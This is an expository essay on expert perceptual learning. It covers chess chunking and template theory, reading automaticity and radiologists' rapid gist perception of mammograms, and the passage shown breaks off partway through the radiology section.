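# Expert perceptual learning and whether people can acquire new native representations

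## What perceptual learning is and what would count as a native representation

Perceptual learning is a lasting change, through experience, in how someone extracts information from what they see or hear. It is clearest in experts. A radiologist may suspect a tumour before searching the X-ray in detail, a chess master notices the important part of a position almost at once, and a practised reader takes in a printed word without spelling it out. Beginners must work through the same X-ray, position or word piece by piece.

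Psychologists and physiologists have studied such changes since the nineteenth century. In 1858 the German physiologist Alfred Wilhelm Volkmann measured how practice helped people tell apart two simultaneous touches on the skin. In 1897 the American psychologists William Bryan and Noble Harter studied how telegraph operators learned to understand and send messages in code. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, these two approaches have largely stayed separate, with some researchers training people on simple stimuli such as tilted lines and others studying real-world experts and the things they are expert in.

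Eleanor Gibson, the psychologist who pioneered the modern field, defined perceptual learning in a 1963 survey as "any relatively permanent and consistent change in the perception of a stimulus array" that follows practice or experience with it. In *Perceptual Learning, Cognition, and Expertise*, Kellman and Massey (2013) use a shorter definition from her 1969 book: experience-induced improvement in the pickup of information. Gibson's examples included wine tasting, map reading, landing an aircraft, and chick sexing, which is telling male chicks from female ones.

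The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perceptual Learning* (2017) uses examples to show what counts as perceptual learning. The change must last, which excludes the waterfall illusion, where rocks seem to drift for some seconds after one has stared at falling water. It must come from experience, which excludes changes caused by laser eye surgery or brain lesions. It must also be a change in perception. If a man goes off his favourite beer because everyone else now likes it, his opinion has changed, but the beer may taste the same to him.

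This last condition is the hardest to apply. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers tended to attribute better discrimination to thinking rather than perception. That changed in the 1990s, when neuroscientists found far more learning-related change in the primary sensory areas of adult brains than they had expected. Other researchers have since found that expertise alters processing within 170 milliseconds of a stimulus appearing.

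Philosophers disagree about what the trained perceiver gains. Susanna Siegel imagines someone who spends months picking out pine trees for felling, until pines begin to look different. She concludes that this person's perception now represents the property of being a pine. Kevin Connolly attributes the same change to a shift of attention towards certain features. On his account, the person has learned where to look, which is a smaller achievement than acquiring a new way to encode what one sees.

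### Discovery and fluency

In 2002 Kellman divided the effects of perceptual learning into two kinds. In discovery effects, people learn which features and relations matter for a task. In fluency effects, they come to extract the same information faster and with less attention. Kellman and Massey contrast novices and experts on five points.

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity (discovery) | Attends to relevant and irrelevant information | Picks up what is relevant, filters out the rest |
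| Size of unit (discovery) | Simple features | Larger chunks, higher-order relations |
| Type of search (fluency) | Serial, one item after another | More in parallel |
| Attention (fluency) | High load | Low load |
| Speed (fluency) | Slow | Fast |

Selectivity is the easiest of these to observe, because researchers can record where people look. Expert fencers attend more to an opponent's upper trunk, while non-experts attend more to the upper leg. Sheridan and Reingold, in a study reviewed in *Psychological perspectives on expertise*, found that expert chess players rapidly distinguished the regions of the board relevant to the best move from the irrelevant ones. But a badly coached golfer may learn to watch the putter instead of the ball. This habit doesn't fit easily with Goldstone's (1998) definition in *Perceptual Learning*, under which the changes improve an organism's ability to respond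 to its environment. It seems better to say that the capacity for perceptual learning generally serves to improve this ability than to require improvement in every instance.

Perceptual learning can make the units that people perceive smaller or larger. Logan, Lively and Pisoni trained six native Japanese speakers to distinguish English "r" and "l" more reliably, which Goldstone would class as differentiation. In unitization, the opposite process, people come to see once-separate elements as one thing, as they do with the letters in a familiar word. Chess players similarly learn to recognise chunks, which are familiar groups of pieces stored in memory as one unit. Learners can also become sensitive to complex relations that they did not register at all before, which Kellman and Massey find the most mysterious kind of discovery. Even a small child who has seen a few trucks can recognise one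 that differs from all of them, so the child must have extracted something that trucks share and learned to ignore the rest.

Much of the vocabulary for describing fluency comes from Schneider and Shiffrin (1977), who distinguished two ways of finding a target in a display. Controlled search is serial, slows as the load grows, and stays under the searcher's control. Automatic detection runs in parallel, hardly depends on load, and is difficult to suppress once learned.

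*Music-reading expertise alters visual spatial resolution for musical notation* measured the gain in speed by how long people had to see a sequence of four notes to match it. Experts needed about 466 milliseconds and novices 1,281. With four letters the groups did not differ reliably (210 and 236 milliseconds), so the experts were not simply quicker at everything. Laboratory training produces a milder form of the same effect. In *Visual discrimination training increases the speed stimulus processing*, people who practised telling Kanji characters apart began extracting information from them earlier and did so faster, and the improvement carried over to unpractised characters.

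The two families partly overlap. Someone who has discovered what to ignore will also be faster, because there is less to take in.

### The telegraph operators

Bryan and Harter's second study of telegraphers, from 1899, is the classic example of fluency and discovery improving each other. An operator receiving Morse code hears each letter as a pattern of short and long signals. In the word "the", T is one long signal, H is four short ones, and E is one short one. A beginner has to identify each pattern, match it to a letter, and hold the letters in mind until they make a word.

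Learners improved for a while and then reached plateaus, where they kept practising without getting faster. After a plateau they often made substantial new gains. Bryan and Harter proposed that during a plateau, the operators were extracting the same information with less and less attention. Eventually they had enough attention to spare to notice larger patterns in the signal, and their speed rose again. Kellman and Massey think this cycle, in which discovery leads to fluency, which leads to discovery at a higher level, may drive the most remarkable human achievements in complex tasks.

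Connolly has built a general theory on a similar idea. On this "offloading view", the purpose of perceptual learning is to shift work from thought to perception, freeing thought for other things. A beginner in a foreign language has to recall definitions and rules of grammar, while a fluent listener simply hears the sentence and can already be preparing a reply. The philosopher Zoe Jenkin objects that infants and non-human animals also undergo perceptual learning, often when there is no higher thought for it to relieve. She proposes that its function is just to make perception work better. Her objection is only to the claim about purpose, so perceptual learning could still have freed the telegraph operators' attention as Bryan and Harter supposed.

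It is less certain whether freed attention explains the plateaus in the telegraph study. *Plateaus and Asymptotes* recalls that early experimental psychologists argued over whether plateaus in training were real. More recently, Gray and Lindstedt (2017), in *Plateaus, Dips, and Leaps*, have treated such irregularities as places to look for people inventing new methods. An operator who found a better way of listening would also show a flat stretch followed by a jump, and a curve of speed against weeks of practice cannot distinguish this from freed attention. The telegraph study therefore makes the cycle plausible but does not prove it. It is also a reason to be cautious about inferring limits, since a learner who has stopped improving may be on a plateau and still able to improve with practice.

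### Five tests for a native representation

People can see objects, faces and depth without lessons, and these abilities rest largely on innate or early-maturing mechanisms. If the cycle of discovery and fluency runs for long enough, a learner might end up with something that works in much the same way for chess positions or chest X-rays. "Native representation" is a working term for that outcome, and psychologists have no agreed definition of it. Here it means a way of encoding a domain that passes five tests:

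1. It is available at a glance, with no step-by-step working out.
2. It costs little attention, so the person can do something else at the same time.
3. The person cannot easily switch it off.
4. It applies to new cases, not only to those the person has practised.
5. It supplies units for further thought. The person can reason with the results, or learn something harder on top of them, without having to assemble them again each time.

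Tests one to three concern fluency and stay close to Schneider and Shiffrin's account of automatic detection. In one experiment from that research, people who had practised looking for certain letters later had to ignore them, but the letters still drew their attention. (In theories of mental modules, specialised systems that run fast and largely regardless of what a person believes, modules are also hard to override, but a skill can be hard to override without being a module.) These people had learned to react to a few shapes, which nobody would call a new way of representing a domain. The tests of new cases and further thought check whether the learner has discovered anything about how the domain is structured.

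The requirement to cover new cases conflicts with a common practice in the field. Researchers who train people on simple stimuli often take a lack of transfer, where people improve only on what they practised, as evidence that perception itself has changed. By that standard, learning that generalised well would look like reasoning. Gibson's examples of chick sexing and X-ray reading suggest the standard is too narrow. A chick sexer, for instance, has to sort chicks that were not in the training set. Connolly and Prettyman (2024), in *Notes to Perceptual Learning*, observe that both examples involve changed perception of similar but new stimuli.

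A memorised fact is not a native representation, however quickly it comes to mind, because it doesn't extend to new cases. A rule that a person can recite does extend to any number of new cases, but the person must notice that it applies and then carry it out. Kellman and Massey note that a student may be able to state that multiplication distributes over addition and still not recognise that structure in an unfamiliar equation. People often have a perceptual skill without being able to state a rule for it. For example, most people can recognise a sister's voice on the telephone but would struggle to explain how.

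A written notation is a different case because it exists outside the person. A page of Russian has the same marks for everyone, but it looks different to someone who can read it. The representation, if there is one, is what the reader has acquired, not the alphabet.

### Reading and multiplication tables

Fluent reading is a useful test of the definition because people have to learn it, and most adults in literate societies do. *From perceptual to lexico‐semantic analysis*, which compares reading with Morse code, describes how children often begin letter by letter, while skilled readers rapidly turn a set of letters into a whole word form. The music study demonstrated this speed, as both groups could match four letters after seeing them for less than a quarter of a second.

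The usual evidence that people cannot stop themselves from reading is the Stroop task, in which they name the colour of the ink and try to ignore the word. They name red ink more slowly when it spells BLUE than when it spells DOG or XXXX, and *What Klein's "Semantic Gradient" Does and Does Not Really Show* attributes this interference to automatic reading. *How Task Set and Task Switching Modulate Perceptual Processes* reports that even a pronounceable non-word interferes more than a row of Xs, which suggests that readers sound it out without being asked to.

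Reading is automatic only within limits. The same paper restricts the question to cases where the reader's attention already covers the whole word, so reading takes little attention but still takes some. *Reading Reshapes Stimulus Selectivity in the Visual Word Form Area* reports recordings from a brain region that responds strongly to text. Compared with when people ignored the text, the region responded much more when they had to decide whether a string was a word, but hardly more when they judged the text's colour. *Automaticity revisited* likewise disputes the textbook view that print always activates meaning. People still show the Stroop effect, but these findings are a good reason to say that they cannot easily switch reading off, rather than that they cannot switch it off at all.

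Reading also extends to new cases. *What Do Artificial Orthography Learning Tasks Actually Measure?* describes training in which people learn twelve invented words, built from four consonants and three vowels and written in an unfamiliar script. They practise only whole words but can then read aloud new words in the same symbols, so they must have worked out which symbol goes with which sound. Reading supplies units for further thought, since a fluent reader thinks about what a sentence claims and builds on that without needing to return to the letters. Reading passes all five tests, with some reservation about the second and third.

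Multiplication tables do less well on these tests. An adult who knows them recalls 12 at once and with little effort on seeing 3 × 4, and theories of skill learning predict that after enough practice the answer will come whether or not the person wants it. The products are also useful as steps in longer calculations, so they partly pass the fifth test. But knowing that 7 × 8 is 56 does not let anyone see the answer to 17 × 18. Most people work that out with a written method, following a rule step by step.

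Expert perception in other fields could resemble either case. A radiologist might read scans as a fluent reader reads words, or might rely on something closer to a huge memorized multiplication table, which is fast on familiar material and little help beyond it. How far does training produce native representations, and in which domains? Where it doesn't fully produce them, does that limit matter for comparing people with machines, which may not share it?

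## Chunks and templates in chess

Much of what psychologists know about expert perception comes from chess. Ratings rank players precisely, published games supply thousands of real positions, and experimenters can shuffle the pieces on a board to remove its meaning while keeping the same pieces. Researchers have used these advantages to work out what a master has stored, which helps to decide whether the master is more like a fluent reader or someone with a very long multiplication table.

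### Recalling a position after five seconds

In 1946 the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot published a study of chess players thinking aloud as they chose a move. The strongest players found good moves much sooner than weaker experts, though they did not consider many more moves or look further ahead. De Groot judged that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

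De Groot also tested players' memory by showing them a position from an unfamiliar master game for between 2 and 15 seconds and having them rebuild it on another board. *Expert Memory* (Gobet, 1998) reports that the grandmaster placed 93% of the pieces correctly after looking for at most five seconds, while the weakest player, still good by club standards, barely reached 50%.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the experiment with a master, a strong club player and a beginner. They used middle-game positions with 24 to 26 pieces and endgames with 12 to 15, all from published games, as well as random positions made by shuffling the pieces. After five seconds with a middle-game position, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. For endgames the figures were 8, 7 and 4. The master had no advantage on the random boards, where all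 three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

The master scored well below de Groot's grandmaster, probably because some of the positions came from the middle of an exchange of pieces, and the master complained of not getting the "sense" of these. On nine calmer positions from a puzzle book, the master scored 81% and the other two players 49% and 33%. The master recognised four of the nine as positions from known games, but recalled them hardly better than the other five (83% against 79%). The skill therefore extended to new positions, as long as they were of a familiar kind, and did not depend on remembering particular games.

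### Using pauses to find the chunks

Chase and Simon assumed that a master can hold no more separate items in short-term memory than anyone else. If there is room for about five, a master who remembers 20 pieces must be storing them in chunks of four or five. It is hard to tell where one chunk ends and the next begins, because players cannot describe perception this fast and eye movements show only the general area that someone is looking at.

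Chase and Simon therefore added a second task, in which players copied a position that stayed in view, glancing at it as often as they liked. They assumed that a player picks up one chunk per glance. Players rarely paused for more than two seconds between pieces placed after the same glance, while gaps that included a new glance averaged about three seconds. The memory task has no glances, so they treated a pause of more than two seconds as the boundary between chunks.

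They then checked this rule against the relations between the pieces. For each pair of pieces placed in succession, they noted whether one attacked or defended the other, whether the two stood on adjacent squares, and whether they shared a colour or type. Pairs with none of these relations made up 3% of those placed within two seconds of each other and 26% of those placed after a longer pause. The figure for pairs picked at random would be 32%. The short-pause pairs from memory closely resembled the pairs that players copied after a single glance (a correlation of .89), but they did not closely resemble the long-pause pairs (.23).

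The kinds of relation inside a chunk were much the same for all three players, so by this measure the master had not discovered relations that a beginner overlooks. The master could, however, group more pieces together and recall more of these groups.

The pause rule has weaknesses. Gobet and Clarkson, in *Chunks in expert memory*, point out that the 1973 master was in his forties and out of practice. They also note that a hand can hold only four or five chess pieces, so a pause to pick up more would look like the start of a new chunk.

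Gong, Ericsson and Moxley (2015), in *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*, identified chunks without using timing. They counted pieces as a chunk if someone recalled them together, with no others in between, on two separate attempts at the same position. In one case, they found a six-piece chunk that the pause rule had split into three. They compared 25 rated players with 25 people who could not correctly say how a knight or a pawn moves. On real positions, the groups differed on nearly every measure of their chunks, and stronger rated players tended to have a higher maximum chunk size. This support for chunks is useful because Ericsson also co-authored a rival theory.

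### How a network learns a chunk

Simon and his colleagues wanted a theory exact enough to run on a computer. They based it on EPAM, a program that models memory with a discrimination network, which is a tree of tests similar to a key for identifying plants. The chess program MAPP used such a network in 1973, and a later one, CHREST, still does.

Gobet and Waters, in *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory*, describe how the program CHREST learns. The program starts at the top of a tree of tests and follows the branches that fit the pattern on the board until no further test applies. The node where it stops holds an "image", the program's record of that pattern. If the image is correct but incomplete, the program adds what is missing. If the image conflicts with the board, the program adds a new branch.

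A castled white king is a simple example. In chess notation, a letter gives the column and a number gives the row. The king is on g1 with a rook beside it on f1, and three pawns on f2, g2 and h2 protect it. Suppose the network already has a node for "white king on g1" whose image contains only the king and the rook.

1. The program finds the king on g1 and follows that branch to the node.
2. The image lacks the three pawns, so the program adds them, perhaps over several encounters. The node now holds a chunk of five pieces.
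3. In another game, one pawn is on h3 instead of h2. The image no longer fits, so the program adds a branch with the test "white pawn on h3" and a new node at the end of it.

In these models, a single test takes about 10 milliseconds, adding to an existing image takes one or two seconds, and creating a new node takes about eight seconds, so recognition is much faster than learning. Five seconds is too short to create a chunk, so a player in de Groot's experiment has to rely on chunks learned earlier.

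MAPP simulated that experiment. It selected a conspicuous piece and tried to recognise the cluster around it. If it succeeded, it put a label for that chunk into short-term memory. It repeated this with other pieces until it ran out of conspicuous ones or had seven labels. It then rebuilt the position by using the network to turn each label back into pieces and squares. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, its accuracy was 73%.

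In Chase and Simon's theory, recognising a chunk also brings to mind a move that often works in such positions. This is how they explain intuition, in which a player sees a plausible move without having worked it out, much as a reader recognises a word.

### How many chunks a master has

The best-known estimate of the number of patterns a chess grandmaster knows is 50,000. Simon and Gilmartin built MAPP, a computer program that recalled positions better than strong club players but worse than masters. They extrapolated that it would need 10,000 to 100,000 patterns to match a grandmaster. Simon and Chase observed that a competent English speaker knows a similar number of words.

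Nobody has counted these chunks directly, and the method used to estimate their number is sensitive to small errors. In simulations reported in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996), recall of random positions rose only with the logarithm of the number of chunks, so each further piece recalled required multiplying the number of chunks by a constant factor. If real positions follow a similar curve, a slight misjudgement of how well grandmasters recall them would change the estimate by a large factor. *Expertise-dependent mental representation in chess* (Küchelmann, Velentzas and colleagues, 2026) cites a range of 50,000 to 1.8 million chunks.

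The psychologist Dennis Holding thought the number was far too high, and that about 2,500 patterns would be enough if players store each one in a general form, regardless of its colour and its place on the board. The disagreement matters for whether chess masters have a native representation, because a general pattern covers many more new cases than one that applies only to certain squares.

Gobet and Simon tested Holding's idea by showing players positions in mirror image, with left and right or black and white swapped. The relations between the pieces stayed the same, so players who relied on general patterns should have recalled these positions just as well. Their recall fell slightly but reliably. Pertti Saariluoma disrupted positions more by swapping two quarters of the board, and players recalled the displaced pieces much less well than those that had not moved. Much of what players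 know therefore seems to be specific to particular squares. A program that stored only ordinary chunks showed the same small drop on mirror-image positions, so the small size of the drop doesn't show that players also have some general patterns.

At the model's rate of eight seconds per chunk, a player could create 50,000 chunks in about 111 hours, yet Simon and Chase thought that mastery takes at least ten years. Gobet argues that players must also learn what the patterns mean, which moves go with them, and how they connect. Players also have to come across the patterns before they can learn them.

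### Several boards at once

The idea that masters keep about seven chunks in short-term memory was already in doubt by the 1970s. Neil Charness had players wait 30 seconds before rebuilding a position, and in some conditions he gave them another task during the wait. If the chunks were only in short-term memory, the extra task should have erased them. Recall fell by only 6 to 8%, and even finding the best move in a different position did not reduce it significantly.

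Gobet and Simon extended this work by showing players up to five positions in a row, for five seconds each, and asking them to rebuild every position. As the number of boards grew, players recalled a smaller share of the pieces but more pieces in total. Most could manage four or five boards with roughly 60% accuracy. At that rate, a player would recall more than 60 pieces from four boards of 26 pieces each, while seven chunks of five pieces would account for only 35.

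One possible solution was that chunks are much bigger. When Gobet and Simon applied the two-second rule to their own data, they found that masters' chunks contained up to 15 pieces. However, any particular arrangement of 15 pieces is rare, so a player who relied on ready-made chunks of that size would need an enormous number of them.

Gobet and Simon's answer was the template, a large chunk with a fixed core and open slots. In CHREST, a node becomes a template when it holds at least five elements and more than three nodes below it share the same type of piece, the same square or the same smaller chunk. The castled king has five pieces, so it meets the first condition. It could meet the second if further games added branches for a pawn on g3, f3 or f4 to the one for h3. All four branches would test for a white pawn, so the program would create a slot for a white pawn with the square left open.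 If it then saw this castled king with another white pawn on e4, it could write "e4" into the slot in a quarter of a second, without creating a new chunk. Real templates are usually bigger, with about ten pieces and sometimes more than 20.

A player who can match each board to a template needs to remember only one template per board and what went into its slots. In Gobet's account, the template is also linked to the name of the opening, typical plans and likely moves. That would make it a good example of a unit ready for use in further thought, but the link to plans is still a proposal. The version of CHREST that Gobet and Waters used learned only patterns of pieces and sequences of moves.

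Template theory assumes that people can hold just three chunks in visual short-term memory, while the older theory assumes seven. Gobet and Clarkson tested this with four masters, four club players and four novices, using both a real board and a computer. In most cases people put back no more than three chunks. On the computer, where chunk size wasn't limited by how many pieces a hand can hold, masters' chunks again reached 15 pieces. Because each group had only four people, the results are better evidence that people hold a few large chunks than that the limit is exactly three.

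### Random positions as a test

Shuffled boards help distinguish theories that make the same predictions about real positions. If masters remember a position by its overall meaning, or take it in as an undivided whole, shuffling should remove their entire advantage, because nothing meaningful is left. If they also draw on a large stock of small patterns, they should keep a slight advantage, since a few familiar patterns will turn up by chance.

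In Chase and Simon's 1973 study, the master recalled random positions no better than weaker players did. The result became a standard example in psychology textbooks, but the study had only three participants. Gobet and Simon gathered 13 experiments with random positions and found that the strongest group recalled more pieces than the weakest in all but the 1973 study. Players recalled roughly one more piece from random positions for every 400 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, compared with about five more from real positions. Most of the experiments were too small to detect such a small effect on their own.

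In one of the experiments, masters placed an average of one piece on a wrong square when recalling a random board, while weaker players misplaced more than three. This is the opposite of what we would expect if masters simply guessed more often, though the differences were not statistically significant.

Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, looked for the same effect outside chess. They combined data from 28 groups, 903 people in all, who had tried to recall material such as shuffled musical notes, lines of computer code in random order and scrambled accounts of hockey matches. The overall correlation between expertise and recall was .41. It was .42 for games and .36 for programming, and in sport it was positive but not statistically reliable. It was higher for music, at .69, probably because several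 of those studies used only five notes with nine possible places for each, so even a random sequence looked fairly normal.

Studies with weak results often go unpublished, and correcting for this lowered the overall correlation to .29. Experts did better in 49 of 55 experiments when studies that reported only the direction of the result are also counted.

Theories based on small chunks predict this modest advantage, while purely holistic accounts do not. Masters may still perceive real positions as wholes in addition to using chunks, and chunks may not produce all of the remaining advantage. Masters are better than novices at saying whether a named square is white or black, and this familiarity with the board could help them remember where pieces stood, even in a meaningless arrangement.

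### Rival accounts

Holding proposed a different theory, SEEK ("search, evaluation, knowledge"), in which masters search more and better, judge the resulting positions more accurately, and remember the gist of a position instead of its layout. There is good evidence that masters think in terms of gist. Strong players spontaneously describe positions by opening and plan, and a description helps their recall more if they hear it before seeing the board than after. People who try to find the best move also remember a position better than people who count the pieces on white and black squares, unless they know a memory test is coming.

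Gist alone does not explain how quickly masters recognise positions. In one study, masters put about 70% of the pieces back in place after seeing a board for one second, which left little time to compose a description. Robbins and colleagues found that a verbal task hardly disturbed players who were memorising positions, whereas a visual-spatial task cut their recall by more than two thirds. This counts against Holding's further claim that players store much of their knowledge in words. A task that occupied general attention reduced recall by a similar amount, so taking in a chess position is fast but still requires effort. Chess perception therefore meets the criterion of needing little attention less well than reading does.

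Some of Holding's criticisms were valid. In their reply, Gobet and Simon accepted that the chunking theory had underestimated how large chunks are and how quickly experts store information in long-term memory. Template theory is partly a response to Holding, and its templates fill much of the role that gist has in SEEK.

Researchers still disagree about whether chess knowledge is general or specific. Linhares and Brum found that stronger players were better at matching positions that shared an abstract idea but looked different. Bilalić and Gobet replied that the players had done so because the instructions told them to. In a 2026 study of a related question, Küchelmann and colleagues showed 51 players 15 diagrams of basic tactics, such as a fork, where one piece attacks two others at once, and a pin, where a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. For each diagram,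 players judged which of the other 14 contained the same idea.

Experts grouped the diagrams neatly by tactic. Novices got only some of the groups right and, for example, put a fork with a pin. Intermediate players' groupings were close to the experts', with a similarity score of .84, where anything above .68 counted as alike. The main change in how players sort basic tactics therefore seems to come early, between novice and competent club player. These players were also told to look for a shared idea, so Bilalić and Gobet's objection applies here too. The study shows that experienced players can classify diagrams by tactic, but not that they recognize a fork at first glance.

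Ericsson and Walter Kintsch propose another explanation of expert memory, in which practice builds a retrieval structure, a fixed framework in long-term memory with places for new information. People who memorise long lists do something similar when they imagine leaving each item at a different point on a familiar route. In chess, the framework would be a mental board. The best evidence comes from one player who memorised a 40-move game without seeing a board, at about two seconds per move. When asked what was on any square, the player could answer within about two seconds and was right more than 95% of the time.

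If masters stored each piece on a mental board with 64 places, they should remember a random position almost as well as a real one. But they place an average of only 5.5 pieces after seeing a random board for five seconds, and about 17 out of 26 after a full minute. Gobet also considers a looser version, in which players file whole patterns into the framework instead of single pieces. This fits the results better, but the patterns then explain most of them. Gobet is comparing rival theories with his own, and he has to fill in details that Ericsson and Kintsch left open. Even so, the poor recall of random boards is a serious problem for the version that stores single pieces.

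Kim Vicente and JoAnne Wang explain experts' recall by the structure of the environment, in this case the chess position. Their constraint attunement hypothesis is that experts recall more because they notice the regularities that matter for the goals of the game. The more regularities a position contains, the greater the experts' advantage can be, which explains why the advantage shrinks as a board becomes more random. Vicente and Wang attributed the small advantage that remains on shuffled boards to the set of pieces, which shuffling doesn't change and which masters know to expect after 20 moves. They proposed choosing the pieces at random as well, and predicted that the advantage would then disappear.

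Gobet and Waters ran that experiment with 36 players. Their boards could lack a king or contain three black knights, and stronger players still recalled more. The result counts against the strict form of the hypothesis, that experts gain nothing when no regularity remains, but it does not refute the broader idea that expertise reflects the structure of the environment. CHREST also captures that structure, as chunks learned from master games.

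### How much recognition contributes to playing strength

Remembering a position well does not guarantee playing it well. If a player's strength comes mostly from recognition, people should improve without searching much more, and should lose little strength when they have no time to search. Charness followed one player for nine years, as the player's rating rose from about 1,600 to just over 2,400. By the end, the player considered fewer first moves, decided faster, and recalled positions in larger chunks, but the depth and amount of search had hardly changed. Chunking theory would predict this result, though it comes from a single case.

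In *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, Bruce Burns (2004) analysed tournaments of blitz chess, in which each player has five minutes for the whole game. Blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' ordinary ratings. This shows that the same people tend to win at both speeds, but not that they play equally well at both. Players can still search a little in blitz, and those who recognise patterns well may also calculate well.

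Other studies found that time pressure clearly harms skilled play. Chabris and Hearst (2003), in *Visualization, Pattern Recognition, and Forward Search*, used a computer to check grandmasters' games and found more and larger mistakes in rapid games than in slow ones. Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Chess Skill*, reported that the difference between two players' ratings predicts the winner less well under shorter time limits. If strong players relied mainly on recognition, time pressure should have hurt their weaker opponents more.

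A more direct approach compares a player's first idea with the move they choose after thinking. *The Role of Intuition and Deliberative Thinking in Experts' Superior Tactical Decision-Making* (Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues, 2012) did this with tactical problems, using a chess program to score the moves. Both experts and weaker players chose better moves after thinking, on easy problems as well as hard ones. Recognition gave the experts a better first idea, which they then improved on by search.

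*Expertise-dependent visuocognitive performance of chess players in mating tasks* (Küchelmann, Velentzas and colleagues, 2024) shows how this balance changes with difficulty. Fifty-eight players wore eye-tracking glasses at a real board and looked for forced checkmates, starting with mate in one move and ending with mate in six. They had up to 150 seconds for each problem. The experts had ratings of 1,850 or more, so many were strong club players rather than masters.

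| | Experts | Intermediates | Novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: correct | 97% | 86% | 57% |
| Easy: average time | 13 s | 41 s | 81 s |
| Medium: correct | 99% | 56% | 29% |
| Medium: average time | 29 s | 77 s | 117 s |
| Difficult: correct | 61% | 25% | 3% |
| Difficult: average time | 99 s | 131 s | 134 s |

On the easy problems, experts made an average of 36 fixations (pauses of the gaze) before moving, and novices made 257. Most of this difference arose because novices took longer to move, since both groups shifted their gaze about three times a second. On the medium problems, 72% of the experts' fixations fell on empty squares, compared with 58% of the novices', and this difference was present within the first two seconds. Earlier researchers have taken fixations between pieces as a sign that experts see groups rather than single pieces, though an empty square may also matter because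 a piece is about to move there.

On the difficult problems, all three groups looked at empty squares about half the time. The experts needed more than a minute and a half on average, but they still solved far more problems than anyone else. What they recognised at first glance no longer gave them the answer, so they had to work it out. A version of CHREST that chose moves by recognising patterns could play chess, but only weakly, which suggests a similar limit.

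Recognizing a familiar solution can also stop someone from finding a better one. This is called the Einstellung effect, from the German word for a mental set. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, gave strong players a position with a well-known winning pattern and a shorter, less familiar win. The players found the familiar win and said they were looking for a better one, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the solution they already had.

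*Inflexibility of Experts*, a companion paper by the same three researchers from the same year, found that the presence of the familiar solution reduced experts to the level of players about three standard deviations below them. This is strong evidence that chess patterns meet the test of being hard to switch off, since the players were trying to set the pattern aside and could not. The effect was weaker in the most expert players, who more often found the better move despite the familiar one.

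## Gist perception in radiology

Like strong chess players, radiologists seem to recognise first and search afterwards. Many say that an image can look "bad" as soon as it appears, before they have found anything wrong. This is an example of gist perception, a judgement about a whole image formed in a fraction of a second, before any detailed search.

Everyone can perceive the gist of an ordinary scene, such as whether it shows a beach or an office, after a very brief glimpse. With medical images, untrained people do no better than chance. Radiologists must therefore have acquired the skill as adults, so studying them is a good way to test whether training can produce a native representation.

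### A global impression, then a search

In 1975 Kundel and Nodine showed experienced radiologists chest X-rays for a fifth of a second, too short for a deliberate search. According to *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance*, the radiologists still noticed more than 70% of the abnormalities. Kundel and Nodine proposed that a radiologist first takes in the whole image and registers any large departure from normal. This global impression then guides a focused search, in which the radiologist looks directly at one suspicious place after another.

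A reader who called every X-ray abnormal would find all the abnormalities, so researchers often use a measure that also accounts for false alarms, called d′ ("d-prime"). The formula is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of abnormal images that a reader calls abnormal, F is the share of normal images that the reader calls abnormal, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. A reader who flags 69% of the abnormal images and 31% of the normal ones has a d′ of 1, as did Kundel and Nodine's radiologists. Radiologists who read mammograms (breast X-rays) without a time limit reach about 2.5 to 3, which means they are right roughly nine times out of ten.

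Eye tracking supports the idea that an early impression guides the search. Kundel and colleagues found that radiologists looked at two-thirds of the cancers within a second of seeing a mammogram, while less experienced readers have to examine most of an image to find a lesion (an area of abnormal tissue). But *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* points out that people can shift their attention without moving their eyes, and faster than their eyes can move. A radiologist's attention may reach the lesion before the eyes do. Simple features, such as the small, white, round shape of a lung nodule, can also attract attention. An early look at a lesion therefore doesn't prove that the radiologist took in the whole image at once.

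### Half a second with a mammogram

The vision researchers Karla Evans and Jeremy Wolfe have studied a different kind of first impression, in which a radiologist can tell that something is wrong but not where. For *A half second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* (2016), Evans, Haygood and colleagues showed radiologists each mammogram for half a second, long enough for perhaps two fixations. A white outline of the breast then replaced the image. The radiologists rated how normal the mammogram had looked, on a scale from 0 to 100, and marked on the outline where they thought the abnormality was.

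When the radiologists saw only one breast, they could tell one with a visible cancer from a normal one with a d′ of 1.16, which corresponds to about 72% accuracy. But they could not reliably locate the cancer. Even when they saw both breasts of the same woman, they marked the right place only 21% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance.

More surprisingly, when a woman had cancer in one breast and radiologists saw only the other, which had no visible cancer, they could still distinguish it from the breasts of healthy women. Their d′ was 0.59, or about 62% correct.

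In *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) asked whether radiologists could also do this with images taken before a cancer appeared. They showed 23 breast specialists 200 mammograms, each of a single breast, for half a second each. The set contained 40 normal mammograms and 40 of each of the four types in the table. They measured performance by AUC, which here is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen abnormal case as more abnormal than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

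| Type of mammogram, compared with normal ones | Median AUC |
|---|---|
| Visible cancer | 0.813 |
| Opposite breast, no visible cancer | 0.648 |
| Two years before diagnosis, signs visible in hindsight | 0.642 |
| Two years before diagnosis, no visible signs | 0.555 |

The last figure means if a typical reader saw 100 pairs of mammograms, each with one from a woman who would develop cancer and one from a woman who would not, the reader would rank 55 or 56 pairs correctly. Someone guessing would get about 50. The effect is small but fairly consistent, as 20 of the 23 readers scored above 0.5. The best scored 0.674.

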